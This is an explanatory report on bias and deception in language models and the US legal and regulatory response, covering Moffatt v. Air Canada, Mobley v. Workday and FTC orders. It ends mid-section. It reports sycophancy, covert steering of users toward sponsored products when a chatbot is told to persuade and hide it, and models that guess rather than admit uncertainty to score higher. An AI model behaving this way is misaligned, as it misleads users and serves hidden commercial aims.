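# Bias and deception in general-purpose language models: harms to consumers and businesses, and the safeguards regulators have asked for

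## What do "biased" and "deceptive" mean when the product is a language model?

A general-purpose language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that people can use for many purposes its developer did not choose in advance. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A shop may use a model to answer customers while an employer uses the same model to rank job applicants. People who call such a product biased or deceptive may mean different things, and a model can have one of these faults without having the others. Both words also have legal meanings, which in the United States are decades older than the technology.

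### How developers train a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes model development in several stages. The developer first gathers text from websites, books and other sources and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An algorithm compares this forecast with the actual next token and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. After "we will refund you within 30", for instance, "days" becomes more probable and other words less so. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and any prejudices in the text, and nobody checks each sentence for truth during the process.

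At this point the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question, so the developer begins post-training. People write sample answers, which the model learns to imitate. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, that gives any answer a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. Raters' preferences therefore have more influence on the answers customers get.

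### Developers, deployers, users and people being judged

The developer builds the model, and the deployer uses it in a product or a decision. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) explains that European Union law makes much the same distinction but calls the developer a "provider". One company can be both. A business that further trains a leading model for its own customers falls between the two roles, and *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that such a business may face legal risk over features it cannot control.

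The person who types a question is the system's user, but the system may also be used to judge people who never see it. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, counts both as consumers. It cites a man who was turned down for more than a hundred jobs where employers used screening tools from the software company Workday. He sued Workday, and a federal court in California let his claims proceed. Rejected applicants usually have no answer to question, whereas a chatbot's customers can doubt what it tells them and look elsewhere.

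### Four meanings of bias

Two meanings of "biased" come from discrimination law. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face leaves one protected group with worse results.

Suppose an employer uses a model to score 100 men and 100 women, and the model adds five points to every woman's score. If 40 men and 40 women get interviews, the tool passes on disparate impact because the selection rates are equal. But it fails on disparate treatment, because the same résumé scores higher under a woman's name than under a man's. Now suppose the employer removes the bonus and the model deducts points for gaps in employment. The tool passes on disparate treatment, because changing the name no longer changes the score. But if more women than men have taken time out to raise children,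 perhaps 40 men and 28 women get interviews, an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often) of 0.7. The ACLU describes a similar case at LinkedIn, where a recommendation algorithm, not a language model, promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, whatever their qualifications.

Stereotyped content is a fault in what a model writes about people. A model that scores résumés evenly, with equal results for men and women, may still make the nurse a woman and the surgeon a man nearly every time a user asks for a story about a hospital. A check of hiring outcomes would miss this stereotyping because nobody has lost a job over it.

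A model that avoids stereotypes can still be politically slanted. When a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise, it might give one side four well-built paragraphs and the other a sentence, even though every statement in the answer could be true. Kuenzler and Schmid use the term "communication bias" for the systematic favouring of certain social, cultural or political perspectives. They distinguish it from skewed training data, which is only one possible cause. Companies can also cause it deliberately through their choices, or accidentally through the extra training meant to limit harmful content. In their reading of the research, most models lean liberal and centre on the United States, with conservative leanings on some issues.

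### Four ways an answer can mislead

An answer can mislead without being biased against anyone. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days. A customer asks its chatbot about the time limit, and it gives the plausible but wrong answer "60 days". This is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Another customer writes that she is sure the limit is 60 days, and the chatbot agrees. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Both customers get the same wrong answer, but a tester who asked only neutral questions would miss the sycophancy.

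Undisclosed commercial steering may involve no false statement. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so readers would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time if nothing influenced them. When search results put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. When the chatbot only listed them first, 26.8% did, an increase that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, and fewer than one in four of those readers reported noticing any bias. When they also told it to hide the persuasion, 40.7% chose one, and an even smaller share noticed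 bias.

Shoppers can partly defend themselves, but only if they know what to ask for. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a request about thirty tokens long removed the tendency to favour sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except for harmful sponsored products.

The last way a model can mislead is by saying something that its other answers contradict. Suppose the shop's chatbot tells a customer who wants her money back that opened goods are non-refundable, but correctly says they are refundable when anyone asks about the policy in general. Missing information cannot explain the false answer. A single mismatch proves little, because models can give different answers to the same question by chance. But if the chatbot consistently answered general questions correctly and gave the wrong answer to customers seeking refunds, that would suggest the cause was its training or the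 deployer's instructions.

### The deception test, applied to a refund answer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy statement the agency still uses (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does.

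A chatbot's answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims decision by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how the parts work. A customer asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The same reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. The tribunal applied Canadian negligence law, and in the United States airlines answer to the Department of Transportation for such practices. So suppose instead that an American hotel chain's chatbot gave the same answer about a bereavement rate.

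The answer is a false express claim. The FTC does not have to find a guest who believed it, because the claim only has to be likely to mislead. The hotel would point to the link in its defense, but the FTC warned in 1983 that fine print may not correct a misleading claim, and that a seller may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth later. The FTC did once excuse a misleading headline for a contest, because nobody could enter without reading the text that corrected it. The hotel's link is a weaker correction than a page guests must go through to book, because they can ignore it.

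A reasonable guest would take the answer at face value. The FTC does not protect outlandish readings, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but this reading is the obvious one. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline customer's reliance reasonable because he had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. When a practice targets a particular group, the FTC also asks how it affects an ordinary member of that group, and people booking in the days after a death are probably less likely than most to check the answer elsewhere.

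Materiality is easy to show here because the FTC presumes that express claims and information about cost are material. The hotel chain could try to rebut that presumption, but on these facts its chatbot's answer meets all three parts of the test.

Materiality is harder to show when a model steers users toward sponsored products. Salvi and colleagues found that a clear "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A company might argue that sponsorship is not material because disclosing it does not change what people choose. But once the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of persuaded readers who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points. The FTC also presumes that missing information is material if the seller knew, or should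 have known, that an ordinary buyer would need it.

### Deception without a deceiver

Nobody at the hotel chain wrote the false sentence or wanted a guest to believe it, but the legal test does not require proof that the company or the model meant to deceive. The same rule applied when Chrysler advertised, during the energy crisis of 1973–74, that its small cars beat the Chevrolet Nova on fuel economy, citing tests by *Popular Science*. The tests supported the claim for Chrysler's six-cylinder cars but contradicted it for those with V8 engines. Chrysler's executives testified that they had meant only the six-cylinder cars, and the FTC conceded that the violation was unintentional. The D.C. Circuit still upheld the finding of misleading advertising in *Chrysler Corp. v. FTC* (1977), writing that "[a]n advertiser's good faith does not immunize it from responsibility for its misrepresentations."

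This is because the harm lies in the buyer's choice. Someone who pays full price because of a false refund promise loses the same amount whether the seller lied or made a mistake. Intent still matters in some cases. The D.C. Circuit struck out two of the four parts of the order against Chrysler, partly because the violation was unintentional. According to Arnold & Porter, a policy statement that the FTC proposed in July 2026 would not treat hallucinations caused by technical limits as a Section 5 concern in themselves, though misstating how often they occur might raise one. The proposal is aimed mainly at companies that market AI systems, so a hotel that misstates its own rates would be unwise to rely on it.

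### The unfairness test

Deception law protects people who are likely to be misled. If a model lowers an applicant's score without her knowledge, she may never have received any statement at all. Her case fits better under Section 5's ban on unfair practices. In a 1980 letter to two senators, the FTC explained that a practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Congress later wrote this test into the statute.

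If a model that screens tenants wrongly turns some away, the injury could be losing a home or having to pay more for another. The landlord would cite cheaper and faster screening as the benefit. The landlord's position looks weakest on avoidance, since people cannot avoid a tool they do not know about. The test is much less useful against the other kinds of bias. The FTC wrote that emotional harm will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and that it would not ban an advertisement merely for offending some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. Stereotyped stories and slanted political answers would therefore usually fall outside the test, unless they led to a more concrete loss.

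Commercial steering generally starts with an instruction, but ordinary training can produce most of the other faults unintentionally. A model trained on text in which some groups appear rarely, or mostly in certain roles, tends to reproduce that skew. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so a model trained to please raters becomes more likely to agree. When a test gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", a model that guesses will outscore one that doesn't.

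## How have biased and false outputs harmed consumers and businesses?

False answers from chatbots have cost customers money, and rejected applicants allege that biased screening tools kept them from getting jobs. Wrong answers have also cost businesses money, including some that never used the model but were the subject of what it wrote. Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits. An allegation is a claim that one side has not yet proved, while a finding is a conclusion that a court or regulator reaches after weighing the evidence. A ruling that lets a lawsuit go ahead is not a finding of harm, because the judge generally assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's facts are true. The rarest kind of evidence about real use is a measured rate, which counts errors or harms out of a known number of cases.

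### A chatbot's promise: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

On November 11, 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly replied that customers could claim the reduced fare after travel, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Nobody produced evidence of whether the two discussed claiming the fare after travel.

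Moffatt paid full fare for both flights and applied for the reduction on November 17, well within the 90 days. Moffatt and the airline then exchanged emails for months. In February 2023 Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and an employee admitted that it contained "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund but offered a $200 coupon. Moffatt did not accept it and claimed $880 at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

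Air Canada mainly argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Finally, the airline relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its tickets, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part.

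Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline had a duty to take reasonable care to keep its statements accurate and had failed to do so, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The two flights should have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare, including taxes and fees. Rivers calculated that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 and awarded the difference, $650.88. The two fares listed in his decision add up to $1,640.36, so he seems to have undercounted by $10. In February 2024, he ordered the airline to pay a total of $812.02, including interest and tribunal fees.

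This finding comes from a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions do not bind other courts. It also does not settle what would happen if a company did produce a contract that disclaimed its chatbot's answers. Air Canada did not explain what kind of program its chatbot was, and Moffatt used it some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may not have run on a general-purpose language model. That matters little to the reasoning, since Rivers would have treated an ordinary web page the same way.

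The sum is trivial for an airline, but a business faces a larger bill when its chatbot gives the same wrong answer to many customers. A thousand claims of this size would come to about $650,000, and insurance may not cover them. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional general liability clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. These clauses don't show how often chatbots cause losses, but a business whose insurer adopts one may have to pay such claims itself.

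### Wrong advice on health, legal rights and money

Wrong advice can harm people who never see it. In 2024 reporters at The Markup, a news site, tested a chatbot that New York City had set up for business owners. It answered that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal there. A tenant turned away because of that answer might not know that a chatbot was involved. The reporters did not document any landlord acting on the advice.

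ChatGPT may have contributed to a case of poisoning that doctors in Seattle reported in 2025. A 60-year-old man had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months, and he told the doctors that he had consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride from his diet. He became paranoid, hallucinated and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked ChatGPT a similar question, the answer included bromide as a substitute without a specific health warning.

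Chatbots can give bad financial advice when a customer's question contains a mistake. In 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked several chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot gave investment advice without correcting the figure, and a saver who followed it could have broken the tax rules. No saver lost money in the test, but real customers often ask because they are unsure of the rules, so such mistakes are probably common.

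### Rejected job applicants: *Mobley v. Workday*

Moffatt had a screenshot of the false answer, but people rejected by a screening tool seldom have comparable evidence. That lack of evidence has become a central problem in the best-known American lawsuit over AI hiring tools.

The ACLU cites Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, who received more than a hundred rejections. He sued Workday in February 2023. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), from Dayton's BIN 1340, reports that some rejections in the case allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs argue casts doubt on whether a person had read the applications. They also point out that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race to the software even though he was never asked to state it.

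One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills named in a job posting and in an application and grades the match from "strong" to "low". The employer sees the grade and can switch the tool off. The court records do not show that a general-purpose language model does the matching, but an employer can easily ask such a model to grade applications, and that would raise much the same legal questions.

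A basic question in the case is whether a software company can be liable when its customers reject job applicants. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains Judge Rita Lin's distinction. A spreadsheet's maker would not be liable if an employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignored the older ones. Workday's software allegedly does more than apply the employer's criteria, because it recommends some candidates and rejects others. Lin therefore let the disparate-impact claim go ahead in 2024, but she rejected the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate.

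In May 2025 Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the standard as a "low bar", because Mobley just needed to make substantial allegations that the applicants had faced the same policy. The ruling's only legal effect was that other applicants would be notified of the suit. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so hundreds of millions of people might join. Lin answered that the size of the group was no reason to keep its members uninformed.

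In January 2026, Workday also argued that the federal age-discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts have held, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The age claim was still in the case in November. Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June Lin kept most of the plaintiffs' recent additions to the suit, including a claim that the software screens out people with disabilities or illnesses through indirect signs such as gaps in employment. Another ruling that day lets applicants outside California use the state's anti-discrimination law, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. Workday calls the claims false and says that its tools look only at qualifications and that it tests them rigorously for harm to protected groups.

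The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday replied on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. More than 15,000 people had joined the age claim by then. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of them "there is no evidence" that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened their applications. It also says the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections and did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged did not include it.

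These gaps are serious because, to show disparate impact, the plaintiffs must compare results for older and younger applicants and tie the difference to the software. They cannot calculate an impact ratio for age from data without ages. Another of Workday's arguments looks weaker. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But people joined the suit because employers had turned them down, so their accounts would consist mostly of rejections from both groups even if the software did discriminate. A fair comparison would need the results of everyone who applied, including those who got the job.

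Rejections alone are weak evidence of bias. The plaintiffs cite a Workday witness who testified that the company's recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or between seven and eight offers per hundred applications. A hundred rejections in a row is worse than that average, but the applicant's qualifications or the competition for those jobs could explain it.

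On March 9, 2027, Lin will hear the plaintiffs' request for a class action and Workday's motion to stop the age claim from proceeding as a group claim. As of late 2026, the discrimination is still an allegation, and the rulings so far concern only whether and how the plaintiffs may try to prove it. In its filing, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". If the court accepts that, future plaintiffs would have more reason to sue the employers who use such tools.

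### Invented sources in a government report

Businesses can also lose money when they sell work that contains a model's mistakes. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report costing about A$440,000 for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The report reviewed a system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

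In October 2025 the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Deloitte acknowledged that some references and footnotes were wrong, but the department maintained that the review's substance and recommendations had not changed. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, though no court or regulator had ordered it to.

Language models can easily invent references because references follow a fixed pattern of author, title, year and publisher. A model can fill in each part with something probable whether or not the work exists, and a reader who does not know the field will see nothing odd. Rudge knew the field, and one of the invented works was a book attributed to a colleague of his.

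In 2023, a federal judge in New York ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and at first defended the citations. The judge penalized them for failing to check the cases and admit the error, not for using a chatbot.

### False statements about a business

A company can lose customers because of a model it neither built nor used. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's account of the company's complaint, former customers said they had searched for the firm on Google and read that it had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued the company. Wolf River blames Google's AI-generated answers, and in March 2025 it sued Google for defamation in a Minnesota state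 court.

In June 2025, Google tried to move Wolf River Electric's defamation case (*Summons*, 2025) to federal court. Large companies often prefer federal courts, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing more cases (Reason, 2026). Judge Jeffrey Bryan ruled in January 2026 that Google had acted too late, because an earlier letter from Wolf River claiming more than $24 million in damages had already put Google on notice that the case could go to federal court (Mealey's, *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says*, 2026).

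Judge Bryan sent the lawsuit back to state court without deciding whether Google had defamed anyone, so Wolf River's account remains an allegation. The $24 million is Wolf River's own figure. According to Reason's blog, the economic losses make the case considerably stronger. Wolf River can point to specific customers who left and the reason they gave, whereas Mobley has to infer why he was rejected.

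The Munich Regional Court in Germany has gone further, holding Google directly responsible for false claims in an AI summary at the top of its search results and issuing a temporary injunction against them, according to UTS (2026), an Australian university. The summary wrongly linked two Munich publishers to fraud, having confused them with other companies. It appeared when people searched for the publishers together with the word "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reports for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle that the judges rejected this because the summary was a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. Air Canada had made much the same argument about its link, also without success. The Munich ruling is preliminary, and Google has announced an appeal.

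Complaints do not always stop the false statements. After the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, a search on February 10, 2026, still returned a substantially similar answer, according to the court record that PPC Land cites. Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026) describes a similar allegation by James Keene, a US author and television producer. He says Google's AI summaries wrongly described him as serving a life sentence, in one case citing a Wikipedia article that contained no such statement. He alleges that false claims continued until at least late September 2026, long after he had told the company about them. Such errors can be harder to correct than those in a newspaper article because a model writes a new answer for each search and may repeat the mistake in different words.

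Keene's case is one of several that American judges have recently allowed to proceed. A federal judge in Illinois let part of it go ahead in September 2026. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a Delaware judge did the same in July for the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's former chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. Neither ruling is a finding that Google defamed the plaintiff.

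### What consumers report in surveys

In September and October 2025, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,073 American adults about AI in financial services. Its *Consumer Welfare in the Age of Generative AI* reports that 55% had actively interacted with AI in the previous three months, and 72% believed that financial companies were already using it. Forty-two percent viewed its growing use in finance negatively and 18% positively. When asked to weigh risks against benefits, 38% thought the risks were greater, 23% thought the benefits were, and 39% were unsure.

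Few people completely trusted financial companies to use AI responsibly, with shares ranging from about 3% for cryptocurrency to 9% for monitoring bank accounts. In Consumer Reports' *AI in Consumer Finance*, 57% said current rules do not protect them adequately, only 8% said they do, and roughly a third gave neither answer.

Consumers may worry about bias when asked about it but still care more about data security and costs. Three quarters of respondents were at least somewhat worried that financial companies' use of AI might produce biased or unfair results. But when Consumer Reports asked what mattered most for improving the services they use, only 22% chose reduced bias and 26% chose higher accuracy, while 49% chose data security and 44% chose lower costs.

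The figures measure rates of opinion and use, not of harm. A customer may distrust a bank's chatbot that has never given her a wrong answer. If a biased model marks down someone's loan application, he may have no complaint because he doesn't know it happened. The survey covers only financial services, so it doesn't show attitudes to AI in hiring or health care.

### Why a list of cases cannot give a frequency

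Lists of cases don't show how often chatbots mislead customers, because they leave out many misleading answers and don't include the total number of answers given. Suppose ten customers won cases over wrong refund advice in a year when chatbots gave a million answers about refunds. If those were the only wrong answers, the error rate was one in 100,000. If only one wrong answer in a thousand led to a successful case, there were 10,000 wrong answers, and the error rate was one in a hundred.

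Most errors are unlikely to reach such a list. Moffatt discovered the mistake only by applying for the money, had kept the chatbot's reply, and pursued the claim for more than a year. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that no refund is available, the customer may give up and never learn that the answer was false. Cases therefore probably overrepresent answers that promise too much, because the company's refusal exposes the mistake. Defamation suits are skewed differently, because they come from people and companies with a reputation to defend and the means to sue Google.

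Screening tools leave even less evidence of harm. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited by Insurance Journal, yet applicants have brought few lawsuits. Experts suggest that many applicants do not know when an employer has used such software, and that suing over new technology is complicated. Rejected applicants usually see neither their own scores nor anyone else's, and they would need both to tell discrimination from ordinary competition. Even the *Mobley* plaintiffs, who can ask a court to compel the release of documents, have not obtained data on applicants' ages, according to Workday. The small number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the tools are fair.

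Databases of AI incidents have the same gaps, along with errors of their own. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that lists the Workday lawsuit at least twice, so a count of its entries would overstate the number of disputes. The two entries are *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Discrimination* (2025) and *Workday Faces Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Discrimination in Job Screening* (2026), which was added after the June ruling. Both rest on allegations. The later entry's summary, labelled "AI generated", misleads readers about Workday by saying that the judge "largely upheld" claims that its software broke the law. She had only refused to dismiss them.

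A rise in the number of entries could mean that models had become less accurate, but it could equally mean that more people were using them or more journalists were writing about them. Companies that run chatbots can better measure the error rate, because they can keep the conversations and check a random sample of answers against their own policies. Outside researchers can calculate an error rate by asking a model a fixed set of questions, though these may differ from the ones customers ask.

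## What safeguards have US consumer-protection authorities asked for?

On March 30, 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a nonprofit research group in Washington, asked the FTC to stop the company from releasing more such models. CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) describes GPT-4 as "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". The request was unusual because American companies generally do not need a regulator's approval before selling a language model. The FTC normally investigates after a release, then negotiates a settlement or takes the company to court.

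### The 2023 complaint and what became of it

CAIDP took some of its evidence of bias from the System Card, a safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could reinforce "harmful stereotypical and demeaning associations for certain marginalized groups". CAIDP argued that OpenAI had released the model with full knowledge of such risks and could not escape responsibility by telling its business customers to display disclaimers.

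That evidence supports a charge of unfairness better than one of deception, because OpenAI had disclosed the fault, although in a technical document that few ChatGPT users would ever open. CAIDP also relied on international principles for AI, which it called "established public policies". The FTC Act lets the agency consider such policies as evidence that a practice is unfair, but not as the main reason for finding it unfair. CAIDP still had to show a substantial injury to consumers.

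| What CAIDP asked the FTC to do | What followed |
|---|---|
| Halt further commercial deployment of GPT models | OpenAI kept selling GPT-4 and released many newer models |
| Require independent assessment before release and throughout a model's life | The FTC did not order this |
| Make OpenAI comply with the FTC's AI guidance before any further release | The guidance remained advisory |
| Set up a public system for reporting incidents involving GPT-4 | The FTC set up no such system, though people can complain through its general fraud-reporting site |
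| Write rules with baseline standards for generative AI products | The FTC wrote no such rules, and its July 2026 proposal is for a policy statement |

The FTC opened the investigation that CAIDP wanted. According to *In the Matter of OPEN AI* (2023), a chronology on CAIDP's website, the FTC had not even acknowledged the group's complaint by May 2023. In July, newspapers reported that the agency had sent OpenAI a long demand for documents. CAIDP presents the demand as a response to its complaint, and the two cover many of the same subjects. But the FTC had another reason to investigate OpenAI, because a software bug that March had exposed some ChatGPT users' chat titles and payment details.

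The FTC's demand to OpenAI works much like a subpoena. The FTC asked how OpenAI trained and tested its models, what complaints it had received about false or harmful statements, and what it knew about whether users understood how accurate the answers were. OpenAI's records could show how often its models make errors, which lawsuits cannot show, but the FTC normally keeps such material confidential. By the end of 2025, the FTC had not announced any charges or a result.

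In October 2024, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), another Washington nonprofit, filed its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) with the FTC. EPIC asked the agency to make OpenAI test its models for errors and biases before and during use, hire independent auditors, stop misrepresenting how accurate the models are, and delete any model that posed an unacceptable risk of error or bias.

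EPIC focused more than CAIDP on businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. A bank that runs its chatbot on one of them cannot easily inspect or repair the model, so EPIC wanted OpenAI to tell such customers about its testing duties and help them run their own tests. EPIC argued that a company breaks the law when it gives others the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive. The FTC has long used this doctrine against suppliers whose misleading sales material reaches consumers.

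OpenAI warned on its website that ChatGPT could sound convincing and still be wrong. EPIC argued that a general warning was not enough when the company made no effort to keep particular answers from misleading people. EPIC's complaint also asked the FTC to hold OpenAI to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but that request lost its basis when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

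### What the FTC told companies about chatbots and advertising

The FTC was publishing advice on algorithms well before ChatGPT. As CAIDP recounts, the agency told companies in 2020 to explain to consumers why an algorithm had denied them something of value. In 2021, it told companies to test algorithms for discrimination before use and periodically afterwards, and not to exaggerate a product's ability to deliver unbiased results. In February 2023, it warned advertisers that it would look for unsupported claims about what AI products can do.

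In a March 2023 post about tools that people can use to deceive others, such as voice cloning, the FTC wrote that warning customers about misuse was "hardly sufficient" and that protections should be durable, built-in features. In a post that May about chatbots that steer their users, it advised companies to make clear when an answer directs someone to a product because of a commercial relationship. Salvi and colleagues' experiment with sponsored books shows why that advice matters.

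None of this advice was binding. A company that ignored it broke the law only if its conduct also met the test for deception or unfairness, and the FTC had to prove that case by case. The agency could also remove its advice, and *Wired* reported in October 2025 that it had taken down several posts about AI from the previous administration, including one on the risk of consumer harm.

### What the FTC ordered companies to do

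The FTC's orders bind only the companies they name, but they show which safeguards the agency can obtain. Most are settlements, in which a company accepts conditions without admitting that it broke the law.

The most extensive conditions came in a case about facial recognition. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used cameras in some stores to flag people it suspected of shoplifting. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches, that these were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that employees followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. It also alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy before using it. The company disputed the allegations but accepted an order in December 2023.

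The order barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. If it later adopted a similar system, it would have to test it before use and at least once a year afterwards, look for differences in error rates between groups, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. It also had to delete the photos it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, tell customers when it took action against them because of a match, and have its chief executive certify compliance each year. EPIC modelled several of its requests on this order, but ChatGPT is harder to test than Rite Aid's system because it has countless tasks and many of its answers have no single correct version. Rite Aid's system had one task, so a tester could compare each match with the person's real identity.

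DoNotPay, which sold subscriptions to an online legal service, advertised it as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. In an order that the FTC finalized in February 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming that its service performs like a professional unless it has evidence. The order does not require the service to give better legal advice, so DoNotPay could comply by changing its advertisements and leaving the service as it is.

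An FTC order made final in August 2025 requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any accuracy claim at the time it makes the claim. This matters because a figure measured on one kind of text may be badly wrong for another. Workado sold a tool that estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text, and it advertised 98% accuracy. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned mainly from academic writing, and that independent testing on general content found 53% accuracy, hardly better than tossing a coin. A teacher relying on the tool could easily accuse an honest student of submitting text written by a language model.

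In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC also set aside one of its AI orders. The 2024 order had barred Rytr from selling a service that wrote customer reviews, because users could generate reviews with invented details. The charges relied partly on the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, which EPIC had also relied on. The agency concluded that its original complaint did not meet the legal requirements and that the order burdened innovation. The orders against DoNotPay and Workado stayed in place. It therefore remained much safer for the FTC to act against a company's false claims about its own AI than against harm that customers might do with the product.

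### State settlements over accuracy and lending

Each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can enforce the state's own ban on unfair or deceptive practices. These officials have dealt with accuracy and bias in two settlements.

In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software uses generative AI to summarise patients' records for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty.

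Reviewers would need to check roughly 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. Checking 10,000 without finding one would support only a rate below about one in 3,300. The result also depends on who decides which errors are severe. Under the five-year settlement, if Pieces advertises such a figure, it must explain what the figure means and how the company calculated it, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably foreseeable harmful uses of its products.

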